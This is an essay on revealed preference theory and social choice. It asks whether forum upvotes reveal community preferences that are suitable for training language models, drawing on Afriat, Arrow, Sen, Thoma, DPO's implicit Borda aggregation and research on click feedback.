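The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. Suppose a cook chooses a sieve over tweezers, tweezers over an enzyme, and the enzyme over a sieve. She has never reversed a choice between two options, but her choices form a circle. The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, rules out circles of any length. In lecture notes on the theory, the economist Alan Isaac explains that the two axioms become equivalent if one observes choices from every pair and every trio of options. If the cook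 had to choose from all three tools at once, she would have to take one she had turned down for another tool on the same menu, which would violate the weak axiom.

Real data never cover every menu. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite list of purchases at known prices. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, one can treat the purchases as those of a consumer maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if they contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict step. A step is strict when the rejected goods would have cost less than the chosen ones. Passing this test doesn't single out one ranking, because finite data often fit several. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, treat as separate questions whether the choices avoid direct reversals, whether a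 single ranking fits them all, and which ranking it is.

### What a shopper provides and a voter doesn't

These results depend on three things that a shopper's receipts provide.

- A known menu. Prices and the amount spent tell the observer what else the shopper could have afforded.
- A choice that excludes the alternatives. Money spent on one basket of goods is not available for another.
- One chooser with a stable ranking. The same person, with the same tastes, made all the purchases.

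An upvote doesn't record the menu the voter chose from. Someone who voted for the enzyme reply in the raspberry thread may have read every other reply, or only the one at the top. Members who came an hour later saw replies that hadn't existed before. The lack of a vote for the dress reply therefore can't be treated as a rejection, because the voter may never have seen it. Testing the weak axiom requires at least two choices from menus with options in common, and Isaac notes that even data on shoppers can't test it if the budgets never overlap.

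A voter also gives up nothing by upvoting an answer, and can upvote several. The theory allows a person to choose several options from a menu, but treats her as indifferent between them. That would be wrong for a cook who upvotes two answers because both address the question but thinks the enzyme answer is clearly better, since her votes don't record that ranking.

Abstention is even harder to fit into revealed-preference theory. Under the Encyclopedia's definition, a chooser must select at least one option from every non-empty menu. A reader who goes through twelve replies and votes for none has not made a choice in this sense, and many readers do this in most threads.

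There is also no natural way to tell a small inconsistency in votes from a large one. For shoppers, Afriat proposed an index based on wasted spending. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a shopper who scores 0.95 could have been just as well off with 95% of the spending. An upvote has no price, so we can't calculate the equivalent waste when a forum's votes form a cycle.

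The third condition fails because the voters change. Suppose professional cooks read a forum on weekdays and prefer enzymes, while home cooks read it at weekends and prefer sieves. The reply recommending enzymes would rank above the reply recommending sieves on Tuesday, and the order would reverse on Saturday. Treated as one chooser, the forum violates the weak axiom, although no member has changed her mind.

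### When everybody accepts the less preferred reply

Suppose the observer has solved all these problems. All 100 members of a forum read the same three replies and vote. Reply A recommends the enzyme, B a sieve and C tweezers. "Accept" here means upvote.

| Members | Ranking, best first | Replies they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C | A and B |
| 45 | B, C, A | B |

B gets 100 upvotes, A gets 55 and C gets none, so B ranks first by acceptance, by a wide margin. But 55 of the 100 members prefer A to B, so A would win a straight vote between the two.

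B is arguably the better compromise. Every member finds it good enough to upvote, whereas 45 members rank A last, perhaps because they refuse to put an enzyme product in their food. B's average position in the rankings is 1.55 and A's is 1.90. If the 55 would be nearly as happy with a sieve, choosing B leaves them only slightly worse off and makes the 45 much better off.

One can also defend A as the reply the community prefers. It beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins every direct comparison. The argument for B relies on how strongly members feel, which neither the rankings nor the upvotes show. The 45 might dislike enzymes only slightly, while the 55 might find a sieve barely tolerable.

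In *Approval Voting* (1978), Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn analysed this kind of ballot, where a voter may vote for as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most votes wins. Brams and Fishburn's strongest results are for voters who divide the candidates into two groups and don't care about differences within a group. Such voters have no reason to misreport their views, and approval voting then elects a candidate whom no other would beat in a direct vote. The 55 members who accept both A and B don't fit this description, because they prefer A to B. The 45 who accept only B could come close, if they care little about the difference between C and A.

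For voters with finer rankings, the result depends on where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the 55 upvoted only A, which would be just as honest, A would win by 55 to 45. If at least 11 of them also upvoted B, B would win, even though nobody's ranking had changed. A forum will therefore tend to favour compromises if members upvote anything helpful, and the largest group's favourite if members upvote only their own favourite.

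The example shows that acceptance can be evidence of a community's preference without ranking replies in the same order. If the community's preference is what the majority prefers, upvotes order two of the three pairs correctly (A over C and B over C). That is better than chance, so acceptance is evidence of preference in this forum. But upvotes reverse A and B, the pair that decides which reply goes first.

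### When the majority has no favourite

In the example above, the majority at least had a favourite. Three members are enough for there to be none.

| Member | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C |
| Ben | B, C, A |
| Cara | C, A, B |

Ana and Cara prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever reply the forum puts first, two of its three members would prefer the same other reply. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each member's ranking satisfies every axiom of consistency, but the community has no preferred reply, if that means one that a majority prefers to each of the others.

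Something similar can happen to a single person. The Encyclopedia describes a buyer of Christmas ornaments who compares three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box beats the second on its red ball, the second beats the third on green, and the third beats the first on blue. In each comparison, the other two colours are equally attractive. The colours correspond to the voters. A ranking like this can't guide a choice among all three boxes, because for each box there is a better one.

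A vote count can't reveal such a cycle. If Ana, Ben and Cara each upvote their top two replies, all three replies get two votes. If Cara is stricter and upvotes only her favourite, B and C get two votes each and A gets one. Sorting by score always gives an orderly list, even when the majority preferences behind it form a cycle. Acceptance density also assigns each reply a number, so it can't show a cycle either. A clean ranking from either measure is therefore not evidence that the community's preferences form a consistent ranking.

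How common cycles are depends on how members' views are distributed. Three people can rank three replies in 216 combinations, of which 12 (about 6%) produce a cycle, but real members don't pick rankings at random. If the replies lie along one dimension, say from quick to thorough, and each member likes replies less the further they are from her ideal, majority cycles can't occur with an odd number of voters. Cycles are more of a worry when replies differ in several ways, such as accuracy, tone and humour.

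Other ways of combining rankings avoid cycles but have other drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can do all of the following: turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, decide between two options only by how members rank those two, and avoid making one member a dictator. Every rule therefore fails at least one of these conditions, and data about the members can't settle which one to give up.

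### Households, markets and other groups

Economists have often treated groups as single choosers, because most spending surveys record what a household buys but not which member wanted what. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household data frequently fail the consistency tests when the household is treated as one chooser. Researchers have therefore moved to models in which members have their own preferences and bargain to an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing. In *Empirical Revealed Preference*, Crawford and De Rock (2013) trace these failures to the group's decision process, which need not produce a transitive ordering even when its members have well-behaved utility functions.

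The results for whole markets are similar. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even when every consumer is consistent, an economy's total excess demand (the amount by which people want more than is available at each set of prices) can follow almost any pattern. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin found in 1996 that individual consistency does have testable implications when the data include individual incomes as well as market prices and total resources. The equivalent for a forum would be a record of who voted for what, which platforms have but researchers who work from public scores usually don't.

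Sometimes a society's summed purchases do satisfy the generalised axiom, the condition in Afriat's theorem. If everybody also faces the same prices, one can write down a welfare function for the society as if it were a single shopper. But Crawford and De Rock warn that this function can't support normative conclusions, "because there is no relation at all with the individuals in the society". The same caution applies to Gerard and Volkova's aim of recovering community-level regularities rather than individual utilities.

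Passing a revealed-preference test is also little evidence of consistency if random choices would nearly always pass. Crawford and De Rock describe the usual check, which is to calculate how often random purchases within the same budgets would break the axiom. Public vote totals would do badly on this check, because they can be ranked even if members vote by tossing coins.

### Who casts the votes

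So far, all 100 members have voted, but in practice a minority of users supplies most of the signal. *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (Pew Research Center, 2021) found that the most active quarter of American adult users wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults. *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (2024) found that the most active quarter made 98% of the public videos and that about half of users had never posted one. The concentration can be greater still in support communities, which are closer to those that Gerard and Volkova studied. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) found that the most active 1% of members wrote about three-quarters of the posts.

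These figures are for posting. Voting takes less effort, so more people probably do it, but public scores don't show how many different people voted on a forum over a month.

Unequal participation is a problem mainly when active and silent members want different things, and there is some evidence that they do. Pew found that the most active tweeters were less likely than others to see the tone or civility of discussions as a major problem. In *The Top Five Reasons for Lurking* (2004), Jenny Preece, Blair Nonnecke and Dorine Andrews surveyed members of online discussion boards. More than half of those who never posted said that reading was enough for them. But compared with those who posted, silent members felt that the community met their needs less well, and they had a weaker sense of belonging. The survey is old and relies on self-reports. Still, silence in these communities was often contentment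 with reading and sometimes dissatisfaction with the group, so it should not be counted as agreement with the active members.

A difference in turnout can reverse a majority. In the forum example, 55 members prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. If one in eleven of the first group and one in three of the second take part, the participants are 5 people who prefer A and 15 who prefer B. Asking them to compare the two replies directly would avoid the problems with upvotes, but it would give B a majority of three to one.

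Acceptance density has its own version of this problem. The density formula counts every past reply once, so a member who has written 100 replies has 100 times the influence of a member who has written one, and a member who only reads has none. If 1% of members write three-quarters of the replies, "typical of the community" mostly means typical of that 1%. Giving each author the same total weight could limit the imbalance, but it would still leave out members who only read.

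### How a trained model pools different people

Asking people for explicit comparisons doesn't remove the aggregation problem. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that models of random choice have two readings. A 55–45 split between A and B could come from one person whose tastes vary from day to day, or from 100 people with fixed and opposing views. The usual methods for training language models on comparisons fit one score per response and treat the split as if it were noise around that score.

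In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as who gave the answer or which criterion they had in mind. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning combines people's views by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each option a voter ranks below it.

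The derivation is short. Let q_ij be the share of comparisons that response i wins against response j, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. The standard model gives each response a score u and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(u_i − u_j), where σ is the function from the DPO loss. The best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response i,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}$$

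The right-hand side is the response's total win rate, which ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with u_i, so the response with the highest total win rate gets the highest score, even if it loses some direct comparisons.

In the forum of 100, the win rates are as follows.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
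| A (enzyme) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (sieve) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (tweezers) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B comes first again. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in about 63% of comparisons, although members preferred A in 55% of the A-B comparisons it was trained on. B leads because the training data also includes comparisons with C, and everybody prefers B to C. Anyone who thinks B is the better compromise may welcome this result, but the training method applies a voting rule that nobody decided on. The ranking also depends on which pairs are compared. If the training set contained only comparisons between A and B, the same method would put A first.

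Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that pooling gives people a reason to misreport. If the 55 pretended to like tweezers better than a sieve, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, and A would come first with 1.10.

As a remedy, they proposed learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. For the forum, A would ideally get a wide distribution, with many high and many low scores, and B a narrower one. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected that the data mixed two standards, and rating each response by the low end of its distribution made the model less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Somebody still has to decide what to do when a wide distribution shows that people disagree.

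DGRO pools people at an earlier stage. Its labels come from density, a single number that doesn't record disagreement between members, so by the time DPO compares two replies, a method like this has no split to detect.

Later work has made the choice of voting rule more explicit. Luise Ge, Daniel Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when scores are weighted sums of a response's features, the standard method can rank one response above another even if everyone prefers the other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) compared training methods by how far users' average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level in the worst case. DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback did worse than Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average in direct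 comparisons. In the forum of 100, that policy would always recommend the enzyme. For Ana, Ben and Cara, whose majority preferences form a cycle, it would give each of the three replies a third of the time.

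## Objections to reading preferences off choices

Even if a forum had only one voter, and so no views to combine, her upvotes might not show which replies she prefers, because people upvote for reasons other than liking a reply. Economists and philosophers have argued for half a century over whether one can read preferences off choices at all. Much of the dispute is about whether a preference is a state of mind or just a pattern in what somebody chooses.

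### From an upvote to a preference

For a member who accepts reply r by upvoting it, the inference runs as follows.

1. The member chose to accept r.
2. People choose what they prefer among the options, as they see them.
3. So the member prefers r.

The conclusion that the member prefers r is incomplete because it doesn't state what she prefers r to. She chose between upvoting r and leaving it alone, so her choice shows at most that she preferred upvoting it. Someone who sorts the thread by votes wants to know whether she prefers r to the other replies. In any kind of voting, people can vote for an option they don't prefer to the others. A citizen usually votes for a candidate because she wants that candidate to win, but she doesn't choose the winner by herself, just as a forum member doesn't choose the order of the replies. Some citizens vote for a candidate they don't want in office in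 order to punish another.

Premise 2 would be plainly false without the words "as they see them", because people overlook or misunderstand options. But those words limit the conclusion to r as the member saw it.

### Votes cast from duty

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen objected that people often choose by following social rules. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. The table gives one suspect's sentence, with invented numbers, and his partner faces the same choice.

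| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 2 years | 20 years |
| He confesses | 0 years | 10 years |

Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess for this reason, they serve ten years each, instead of the two they would serve if both kept to a rule against informing. An observer who saw both stay silent and read their preferences off their choices would wrongly conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free. Both suspects act as if they had different preferences, and as a result both get more of what they actually want.

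The example also involves preferences that no choice could reveal directly. A suspect ranks the four possible sentences, but he cannot choose one, because his sentence also depends on what his partner does. If people had preferences only between things they can choose, one couldn't state the dilemma.

A forum might ask its members to upvote every serious answer by a newcomer, so that newcomers come back. All the regulars benefit from this, but each would rather spend her own votes on the answers she likes. If they all do that, the newcomers leave. A conscientious regular upvotes a newcomer's paragraph about tweezers because she prefers a forum where people follow the rule, even though she thinks the enzyme is a much better idea.

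### Votes cast from politeness

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. If news of torture makes you feel ill and you act to stop it, he counts that as sympathy, since you also relieve your own distress. If the news leaves you no worse off but you act to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, he counts that as commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her, so her choice is a poor guide to her welfare.

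Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that he would have taken the small one. The second can't see the problem, since the small one is what the first boy got. If the first boy had been thinking of his friend's enjoyment, he would have no complaint. He complains because he would have chosen the small apple out of good manners, while wanting the large one.

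Good manners can affect votes in the same way. The person with ten pounds of raspberries might upvote everyone who answered, including somebody who recommended better tweezers, because they all took the trouble to reply. She would rather the tweezers reply ranked low, so that nobody else wasted a weekend on it, but her vote raises its rank.

Defining utility as whatever a person's choices maximise preserves the link between choice and welfare. Under this definition, even someone who asks for something out of politeness is maximising her utility. Sen called this "definitional egoism" and pointed out that it requires only that people choose consistently, which a saint and a miser can both do.

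A more moderate answer is to use "preference" for a total ranking that includes politeness, duty and everything else the person counts as relevant to her choice. In this sense, the asker does prefer to upvote the tweezers reply. But this is a preference about how to vote. Her ranking of the replies as advice is only one of the things that went into it, so her vote doesn't show what that ranking was.

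### The last apple and the least bad reply

Erna, a dinner guest, leaves the last apple but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but she isn't confused. She is following the norm that polite guests don't take the last piece. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

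*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older models started from a preference with some definite content, such as pleasure, and judged choices by whether they maximised it. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats consistency as a property of choices alone. Sen challenges this basic idea. If he is right, choices cannot be called consistent or inconsistent until somebody adds information about what the chooser was trying to do.

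An upvote can depend on the other replies, much as Erna's choice depends on the orange. Suppose a member finds two jokes and a passable reply about sieves under the raspberry question. She upvotes the sieve reply because at least it's an answer. If the enzyme reply had been there too, she would have upvoted that instead. If we treat each reply as a separate yes-or-no choice, she accepts the sieve reply in one thread but doesn't in the other, although neither the reply nor her taste has changed. She is following a simple rule, to upvote the best answer available, but the vote record doesn't include that rule.

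Pooling accepted replies from different threads, as DGRO does, is a problem because those replies had different alternatives. A reply accepted because the only alternatives were jokes then counts as much as one chosen over several good answers.

Sen's main formal result in the 1993 paper also applies to communities. Arrow's theorem requires a group's ranking to be complete and transitive. Sen extended the theorem so that it doesn't require the group's choices to be internally consistent. A forum that gives up on a consistent ranking therefore still faces a version of Arrow's problem.

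### Romeo's mistake

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses Romeo to show that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet asleep in the tomb, takes her for dead and drinks poison. A life with her was still open to him, so an observer who looked only at his real options and his choice would conclude that he preferred death to life with her. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, quotes Hausman's conclusion that economists can't infer preferences from choices without premises about what the agent believes.

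On Food52, a member who upvoted "I would eat them!" may have believed that reheating makes forgotten vegetables safe. If so, she voted for unsafe advice even though she wanted safe advice at the top of the page. If somebody had corrected her, she would have changed her vote because she still wanted safe advice. A language model that learns from her original vote learns to give people unsafe advice, which she didn't want them to have.

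Suppose a member upvotes a reply whenever p × v is greater than 1, where p is the probability she assigns to the advice working and v is how much she would value it if it did. A member with p = 0.9 and v = 2 upvotes the enzyme reply, and so does a member with p = 0.3 and v = 6, because the product is 1.8 for both. The first is fairly sure that the enzyme works and would be mildly pleased if it did, while the second doubts it but would be delighted.

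To work out v from the votes, a researcher needs to know p, but she can get p from the votes only if she already knows v. Clarke quotes another philosopher, Alexander Rosenberg, who argues more generally that we can infer people's beliefs from their behaviour only by assuming something about their preferences.

### Preference as shorthand for choices

These objections all assume that a preference is distinct from the choice it leads to, which some economists deny. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a defence of what they called "mindless economics". Clarke, a philosopher, describes them as accepting almost all of a set of positivist doctrines, according to which economics explains choices by external circumstances such as prices and taxes, and only data about choices can test its models. This view has some appeal, because an economist who wants to forecast how a tax will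 affect sugar sales needs to know how much people buy at each price, but not whether they buy it from habit, duty or taste.

Clarke rejects most of the package, including the claim that only choices count as evidence. He keeps the idea that statements about preferences in economic models are shorthand for statements about choices. When an economist writes that Eve likes lobster at least as much as steak, she commits herself only to the claim that in some circumstance, possibly one that never arises, Eve would choose lobster when steak was also on the menu. Clarke compares this to a map on which a blue line between London and Bristol stands for a motorway. People can use the map without believing that motorways are blue lines. Similarly, an economist can use the shorthand without believing that preferences in the everyday sense are nothing but choices.

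In another of Clarke's examples, experimenters offer a man called Conor different bundles of x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi. They find that he takes whichever bundle has the higher value of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln x + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln y$$

Offered a choice between four Cokes and one Pepsi or two Cokes and three Pepsis, Conor takes the first bundle, which the formula scores at 0.92 for him, against 0.83 for the second. Another subject, Helen, gives each drink a weight of one half, so she takes the second bundle, which scores 0.90 for her, against 0.69 for the first. The formula describes what Conor and Helen would choose, not what they desire, so a psychologist's objection that people rarely choose what they desire most doesn't count against it, even if it is true. Evidence other than choices can still bear on the formula. If the skin's electrical response to a can of Coke predicts a person's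 weighting, the experimenters can measure that response instead of running a year of trials.

Acceptance density has a similar role to the skin response. It predicts votes better than chance, though it isn't itself a vote. On Clarke's account, that is enough to make it evidence of preference, meaning how people would vote. But Clarke defends the shorthand only for economics as a descriptive science, and leaves aside its use in judging policy. He also says he doesn't address Sen's 1973 objection or Hausman's argument from belief.

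Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, sees further advantages in treating the chooser's mind as a black box. Doing so keeps economics distinct from psychology, protects it from doubts about particular psychological theories, and lets one model cover people who decide in quite different ways. A mental account of preference can have these advantages too. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects and leave open what it is made of. An economist can therefore attribute a mental preference to a shopper without any theory of her brain.

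Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also argues that mental states are too general to match the options that decision theory ranks. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to treat coffee on a quiet day and coffee before a meeting as different options, but hardly anybody has attitudes about options this specific. She just likes coffee and wants to stay calm. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) therefore recommends describing the options in whatever detail captures the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain those choices. Gerard and Volkova did something like this when they replaced global density with local density, which takes the context of each reply into account.

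Thoma shows that everyday desires don't match the preferences in economic models. But a functionalist can say that the woman's preference is whatever process leads her to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she isn't aware of all of it. This claim is substantive because, if somebody observed her only on quiet days, "always coffee" would fit the record but be wrong about the process. Clarke could agree that it was wrong, since his patterns cover circumstances that haven't arisen. But he would still need a reason to expect tea on a morning that nobody has observed, and her wish to stay calm is the obvious one.

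### Options as the chooser sees them

Thoma answers the argument from belief by conceding that an observer must know something about the chooser's mind, but only enough to describe the options. The description must fit what the chooser believes about them and include any feature that would change her choice if she came to believe it was present or absent. Under this description, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, and we need not say that he preferred death to life with her. His preference can still be a pattern of choice, because the descriptions of the options already include his beliefs.

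Thoma's proposal seems to me a good answer to the charge that revealed preference theory is incoherent, but it makes vote data much harder to use. Suppose two members upvote the same reply, one because she has tried the advice and the other because he wrongly believes that its author is a professional cook. Under the proposal, they may have made different choices even though the site recorded identical upvotes. A researcher who accepts the proposal can't treat the vote log as a complete record of choices and has to find out what the voters believed.

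Critics also raise a more philosophical objection about which features belong in the description of a reply. A member notices that a reply cites a source and that its author has a green profile picture. If the source would change her vote but the picture wouldn't, only the source belongs in the description. Presumably this is because she cares about sources and not about the colour green. But the behavioural view was supposed to leave out what people care about, so the critics conclude that Thoma's proposal implicitly relies on mental preferences.

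Researchers could find out whether sources affect a community's votes without a theory of why they do, by adding sources to replies, removing them and counting the votes. But they would have to run that experiment. In an archive of old threads, the replies with sources may also be longer, more careful and by better-known members, so any extra votes may not be due to the sources.

### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

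If a preference is a pattern of choices, saying that a member upvoted a reply because she preferred it seems to explain nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, calls this the no self-explanation objection. She also considers the objection that a science should give causal explanations, other things being equal, and that revealed preference approaches don't. She argues that both objections rely on an account of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject in favour of a unificationist one, on which we explain things by bringing many facts under a few patterns. Saying that a forum's members favour replies with sources might bring thousands of votes under one pattern, even if it adds little to our understanding of any single vote.

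This is a good defence if the aim is to summarise votes or predict more of them. It helps less with working out what would happen if the forum changed, because that requires knowing what causes the votes.

A defender of the behavioural view might reply that choices can be causes. On one popular account of causation, X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X alone. Standard theory requires that if the woman with the coffee prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea. Suppose somebody jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea. If the choice is the preference, her preference has changed, and she should go for the toss that might win her tea. But she will still go for the toss that might win her coffee, because whatever makes her like coffee is still there. Similarly, if a faulty script turned one of a member's upvotes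 into a downvote, her votes on other replies would stay the same. To change both choices, one has to change what causes both of them, and a common cause of people's choices is close to what most of us mean by a preference.

One could instead treat circumstances as the cause of choices and preference as the link between the two. That works well for prices, but less well when the circumstances include expectations. Suppose two members don't upvote a long, careful reply at the bottom of a thread. Ruth likes it but thinks a vote would be wasted, because she expects that nobody else will scroll that far. Paul can't stand long replies. If the moderators moved the reply to the top, Ruth would upvote it and Paul wouldn't.

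Their votes so far are identical. But if Ruth has told a friend that it's a pity about that reply, we have some reason to expect her to change how she votes, which is easy to explain if preferences are states of mind. A behavioural theorist can count Ruth's expectation as one of her circumstances, but he then needs much of the psychology he set out to avoid.

### Whether redescribing the options answers Sen

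Thoma's method also applies to Sen's cases. If taking the last apple and taking one of several pieces of fruit are different options, then Erna is consistent. Likewise, the suspect chooses to keep a rule, and the asker chooses to thank a stranger. But options can be divided too finely. If every thread presents members with new options, no two menus overlap, and no set of votes could violate the weak axiom. Thoma's test limits this by counting only the differences that would change a choice. But past votes don't usually show what would have changed them, so in practice the observer must rely on knowledge of manners, rules and aims, as Sen argued in 1993.

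Even if we redescribe each choice perfectly, we can't infer from an upvote that the voter prefers the reply. Described accurately, the regular's dutiful vote shows that she prefers encouraging a newcomer, which has little to do with tweezers. The asker prefers being polite, and the member who upvoted the sieve reply prefers an answer to a joke. An economist who only wants to predict votes can accept all this. The newer versions of the theory can therefore avoid the charge that they misdescribe people like Erna as inconsistent. They don't remove the gap Sen found between what people choose and what they want, but they may not need to for their own purposes.

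### What each meaning of preference does for the correspondence

Gerard and Volkova need to address that gap because they use acceptance to decide which replies a model should learn to give. Both meanings of "preference" cause problems for this use.

If a member's preference is a pattern in how she votes, then recorded votes show her preference almost by definition. The inference can still fail, because a log can contain votes by automated accounts and because the pattern includes votes she would cast in threads she has never opened. But we can't conclude from the pattern alone whether to give her more of what she votes for, because it includes her courtesy votes and her mistakes. Expecting her to repeat a mistake helps us predict her votes, but it doesn't give us a reason to help her make it.

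If her preference is instead a state of mind, there is more reason to give it weight, because it concerns what she thinks is better. But her votes are then only evidence of that preference. How good the evidence is depends on which replies she saw, what she believed about them and why she voted, and a public score doesn't include any of this.

Votes can still be evidence of preference on the mental reading. If politeness accounted for 100 of the upvotes for each reply in the raspberry thread, the enzyme reply would still lead the dress reply by 174 points without those votes. Motives that raise all replies equally don't affect a comparison between two of them. Votes become less reliable evidence when motives favour one kind of reply, as a rule about newcomers does, or when a wrong answer is more convincing than a right one. How often this happens is an empirical question, and neither side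 of the philosophical dispute can answer it by defining "preference".

An argument can't rely on both meanings of "preference" at once. For example, someone might argue that a community should get what it votes for, because votes reveal what it prefers and it should get what it prefers. The claim that votes reveal preferences is safest if preferences are patterns of choice, but the claim that a community should get what it prefers is plausible only if preferences are something more.

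Gerard and Volkova cite Hands's history of revealed preference theory twice, once to support the idea that noisy behaviour can yield stable community-level preferences, and once for the warning that observed behaviour isn't the same as endorsement or consent. These uses are consistent if community-level preferences are only regularities in what members do, and most of what Gerard and Volkova write about acceptance fits that reading. But they also describe acceptance as a signal of "collective consensus", and a consensus requires people to agree about something. Members can upvote the same reply for different reasons, such as duty, politeness or a false belief, without agreeing about the reply.

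## What clicks and votes can teach about preference

Designers of search engines and recommender systems have long needed to know how much behaviour reveals about preference. They have enormous records of clicks, views and purchases but few direct comparisons, because people rarely stop to rate things. Over time, they stopped treating a click as an endorsement and looked for narrower conclusions that clicks do support. Similar methods work for votes, but only with information that a public score leaves out.

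### Clicks as comparisons

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who starred in the original *Time Machine* film. Five judges, who didn't see Google's order, later ranked the results on each page by how promising their summaries looked.

The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Either Google usually put the better result first, or the students trusted Google's order. To find out, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly altered the results for some of them, swapping the top two or reversing the whole page. None of the students noticed. I pooled the ordinary and swapped pages and counted only searches in which a student clicked just one of the top two results. The first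 result got 34 of 36 clicks when the judges thought it was better, and still got 15 of 24 when they thought the second was better. The students responded to relevance, but they also favored the top result more than its relevance justified, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias.

Clicks also depended on what else was on the page. When the reversed order put worse results near the top, students clicked worse results on average. Similarly, a forum member might upvote a passable reply because the others are jokes.

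The researchers concluded that a click can show that a result looked better than one the student had passed over, but not that it is good on an absolute scale. Suppose she clicks the third result and not the second. People mostly read such pages from the top down, so she probably saw the second result and decided against it. The table shows how often three rules for inferring preferences this way agreed with the judges, when the judges had a preference.

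| A clicked result is better than… | Ordinary pages | Reversed pages |
|---|---|---|
| every unclicked result above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| any result clicked earlier | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| the unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |

Comparing a click with the skipped results above it came fairly close to asking people directly, given that two judges agreed in 89.5% of cases on the ordinary pages. This rule also held up when the results were reversed. Comparing a click with the result just below it looks slightly better on ordinary pages, but it mostly confirms the order Google chose, since someone who blindly clicked the top result every time would already score 62.4%. The first rule is safer because it uses only clicks that go against the displayed order, but it provides no information when someone clicks only the top result.

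The sample was a small group of students, but the main finding held up in a longer study. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) found in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* that such comparisons were also reasonably accurate across a series of reworded searches.

The Stanford researchers' rule for pairing Reddit comments uses similar logic, since it keeps a pair only if the later comment outscored the earlier one. But a Reddit score doesn't show whether anybody who upvoted the enzyme reply had also read the one about the dress, whereas an eye tracker shows which results a student looked at.

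### Preference and confidence

Another way to weaken the inference is to keep every observation but trust some more than others. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky did this for television recommendations. They knew how much of each programme a household had watched, but nobody had rated anything. They turned each amount of viewing, r, into two numbers:

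$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

Here p is a guess at whether viewer u likes programme i, and c is the confidence placed in that guess. The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows with viewing. The model then gives each viewer a list of numbers x and each programme a list y, and chooses them to minimise

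$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The product of the two lists is the predicted preference, and the part after λ keeps the numbers from growing too large.

If a viewer has watched a cooking show ten times, a quiz once and a football match never, the model records preferences of 1, 1 and 0, with confidences of 401, 41 and 1. These confidences use an α of 40, which Hu and colleagues found to work well. If the model predicted 0.5 for all three, the squared errors, weighted by confidence, would be 100.25, 10.25 and 0.25. Training therefore does far more to correct the prediction for the cooking show than the one for the match.

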